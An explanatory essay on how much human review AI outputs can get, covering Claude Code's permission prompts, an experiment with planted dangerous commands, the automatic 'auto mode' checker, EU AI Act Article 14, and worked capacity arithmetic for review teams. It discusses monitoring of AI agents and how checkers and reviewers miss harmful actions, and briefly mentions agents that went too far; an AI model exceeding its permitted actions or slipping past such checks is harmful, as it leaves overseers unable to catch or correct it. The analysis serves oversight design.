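Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous.

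Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, researchers replaced a routine request with a dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it, according to the software vendor Hyrax. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline looks like fatigue, but testers who approve quickly also get through more requests, so the later figure may come partly from less careful people. The testers may also have had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic was replacing these permission requests with an automatic checker, so it had an interest in the result. Even if the true detection rate were twice as high, people would still miss nearly three-quarters of the dangerous commands.

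Users rejected whole plans far more often, 39% of the time. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through single requests by reflex. That is plausible, but bad plans are probably much more common than dangerous commands, and some users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic checker, called auto mode, the default for individual and team subscriptions. Enterprise customers still have to switch it on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools to limit the damage they can do. A sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's attention during the task, but someone has to configure it for each new capability.

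These results come from programmers who wanted to finish a task and had to interrupt it to answer each request. A trained reviewer whose only job is to read AI answers, and who has enough time for each one, may do much better.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse an output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority,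 and to support them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since amended the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Even then, most coding agents and customer-service chatbots will remain outside Article 14 unless somebody uses them for one of the high-risk purposes.

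The Article sets no minimum time per output and no share of outputs that a person must read. A company could appoint one well-trained overseer, give them a stop button and send them 50,000 outputs a day. In six hours of work, the overseer would have less than half a second for each. A regulator might argue that this isn't effective oversight, but couldn't cite a numerical limit in the Article.

Naito points out that rules like Article 14 assume that reviewers can examine what they approve. He borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Elish for a person who takes the blame for a system's failures without real control over it. A reviewer with half a second per output would be an extreme example.

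### A worked design

Suppose an AI system produces 50,000 outputs a day, and 50 of them are harmful. Ten reviewers who need three minutes per output can read 1,200 a day, or 2.4% of the total, and they catch 80% of the harmful outputs they read.

If they choose outputs at random, they see 1.2 harmful ones a day on average and catch about one. The other 49 get through.

Now suppose software ranks the outputs, and half of the harmful ones fall in the top 1,000. That is somewhat better than the hate speech detectors managed on Twitter, where half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2%. Reviewers who read the top 1,000 see 25 harmful outputs and catch 20. They have 200 reads left, which they use on a random sample of the other 49,000 outputs. Those contain the remaining 25 harmful ones, so the expected number of catches per day is:

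200 × (25 / 49,000) × 0.8 ≈ 0.08

That is about one every 12 days. Altogether, roughly 30 harmful outputs a day still get through.

The random sample takes a sixth of the reviewers' time and finds only one case every 12 days, but it shows the operator what kinds of harm its ranking misses. Reviewers could spend that time on the next 200 outputs in the ranking instead. If the ranking is any good, a lower proportion of those outputs are harmful than of the first 1,000, which means no more than five. Reviewers therefore catch at most four fewer cases a day by using the random sample.

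Estimating how many harmful outputs the ranking misses takes a long time. In an average month, the team would find two or three cases in the sample, and in about one month in 12 it would find none. After a year it would have about 30 cases. If it knew its own catch rate, it could then estimate that the ranking missed between 17 and 36 harmful outputs a day (the true number here is 25).

Finding a single error can be useful much sooner if the errors repeat. If all 25 come from the same fault in the model, the operator can correct it after finding the first error, by which point the ranking will have missed about 300 harmful outputs. If they come from 25 unrelated faults, correcting one leaves the other 24.

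The design depends heavily on the 80% catch rate. The radiologists in the planted-mammogram study caught 70% of cancers in routine work. At that rate, reviewers would catch 17 or 18 harmful outputs a day in the top 1,000. At the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, they would catch three or four a day, and the random sample would find one case every 72 days. An operator should find out how much harm its current reviewers notice before it hires more.

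### Ten times the output

If the system produces 500,000 outputs a day and the share of harmful ones stays the same, the top 10,000 contain 250 harmful outputs, half the total, and the staff can still read only 1,000 of the 10,000. If the 250 are spread evenly, reviewers see 25 and catch 20, as before. If all 250 are in the first 1,000, they catch 200. With a real ranking, the number caught would fall somewhere between 20 and 200.

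| Per day, with ten reviewers | 50,000 outputs | 500,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 50 | 500 |
| Caught if all 1,200 reads are random | about 1 | about 1 |
| Caught in the top 1,000 | 20 | 20 to 200 |
| Average gap between finds in the random sample | 12 days | 7 to 12 days |
| Harmful outputs that get through | 30 | 300 to 480 |

The number of cases that get through rises by a factor of 10 to 16. At worst, reviewers still catch 20 a day while 480 get through, and they find a case in the random sample about once a week instead of once every 12 days.

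To find the same share of the harm as before, the team would need to read all of the top 10,000. The random sample can stay at 200, so the total would be 10,200 reads a day, which would take 85 reviewers instead of ten. The operator could also avoid the problem by keeping output at 50,000, which a platform can't do with other people's posts.

### Rules for a review system

The last column of the table labels the finding behind each rule as "measured", "modelled" or "inferred". A measured finding was observed in real work or an experiment, a modelled finding follows from a mathematical model, and an inferred finding is a reasonable reading of evidence about something else. Even the measured findings come from particular settings, so applying them to another AI system takes some judgement.

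| Rule | Finding behind it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tie output to review capacity | Waits rise steeply near full capacity, and above it the backlog keeps growing | Modelled |
| Reserve time for random audits | In a simulation, software that never asked for reviews of videos left about 38,000 online, 95% of them harmful | Modelled |
| Test reviewers with planted cases | Testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands | Measured |
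| Publish the backlog's size and age | Agents' pull requests had median waits of hours but averages of more than 80 hours for two agents, and open requests didn't count | Measured |
| Set in advance what stops when the queue overflows | curl closed its queue for a month, and no flood of reports followed | Measured at curl, inferred for AI |
| Ask people about plans, not every step | Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests | Inferred |

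For the first rule, an operator can calculate how much the system may produce:

maximum outputs per day = (reads available − audit reads) / share that people must read

A team that can read 1,200 outputs a day, and uses 200 of those reads for audits, can oversee at most 50,000 outputs a day if it must read the top 2%. If half of the reviewers are ill, the maximum falls to 20,000. If the team plans to use only 90% of its time, which leaves room for slow cases and busy days, the maximum is 44,000. Some actions, such as large payments, always need a person's approval. The team must review all of these, so it could handle 1,000 a day if it did nothing else besides audits.

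The formula can't determine what share of outputs people must read. In this design, reading 2% of outputs means accepting about 30 missed harmful ones a day, which might be tolerable if they are clumsy emails but not if they are wrong drug doses.

The operator should subtract audit time before setting the maximum, as the formula does. If reviewers do audits only when they have time left, they will probably stop doing them in the busiest weeks, when hurried mistakes are most likely. Planted cases can't replace these audits, because they test only whether reviewers notice known kinds of harm.

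The operator should publish how many outputs the system released unread, along with the backlog's size and age. Each day, reviewers in the worked design finish their 1,200 reads and have no backlog, but 48,800 outputs go out unread.

The rule for stopping work should specify when to stop and what to stop first. For example, an operator could halt payments and file deletions as soon as the wait for review exceeds the time in which they can still be reversed. Drafts that a customer will read before using could continue for longer. The operator should write the rule down beforehand, because once a queue overflows, the manager may be under pressure to keep the system running. curl's closure is encouraging, but its team could ask volunteers to wait a month, while a hospital or a bank would need another way to do the work while its AI system was off.

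### Will machine checkers make human capacity irrelevant?

All of these rules ration human attention, which may soon be pointless if machines check better. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. If a tester had reviewed the 11% that auto mode missed and caught 13.6% of those, the total would have risen by only 1.5 percentage points. Operators can also run more copies of a machine checker as output grows.

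According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, an earlier version of the checker missed 17% of the real cases in which an agent went too far and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. A checker that performed equally well in the worked design would catch 41 or 42 of the 50 harmful outputs a day, twice as many as the ten reviewers would, and would wrongly stop about 200 acceptable ones. The checkers are also likely to improve.

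This is a strong case against asking people to approve every action. But at ten times the output, the same checker would miss 85 harmful outputs a day, more than the system used to produce in total. Naito argues that the absolute number of serious failures is what matters in high-loss fields, and that this number rises whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls. The checker would also wrongly stop about 2,000 acceptable outputs a day. Having a person review each of those before release would alone take more than the team's 1,200 reads.

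Someone also has to measure how well the checker works. Anthropic could calculate the 89% because its researchers had chosen commands they already knew to be dangerous. The figure doesn't show how the checker handles kinds of harm they didn't think of, and a second model may miss the same things the checker does.

People can meet Naito's requirement to verify the machine's checks without rechecking every verdict, since a random audit can estimate the checker's error rate. But the better the checker becomes, the more people have to read to find its mistakes. If eight or nine harmful outputs a day escape the checker, reviewers reading 200 random outputs a day would find one about every 37 days, compared with every 12 days in the original design.

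Removing one human check can also create more work for another. Among Anthropic's team and enterprise customers, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests. They may have been more productive anyway, but if auto mode is the reason, colleagues who were already spending 90% of their review time on pull requests would need 112% of it.

In a passage quoted by Resilient Cyber, Anthropic described the earlier checker as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The experiment instead tested quick approvals by people in the middle of another task, which machines already do much better. An operator that hands those approvals to a machine could move its reviewers' time to random audits, disputed blocks and the few actions it can't reverse. It would need far fewer reviewers per output, but without any, it would have no independent way to notice that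 the checker had begun to fail.
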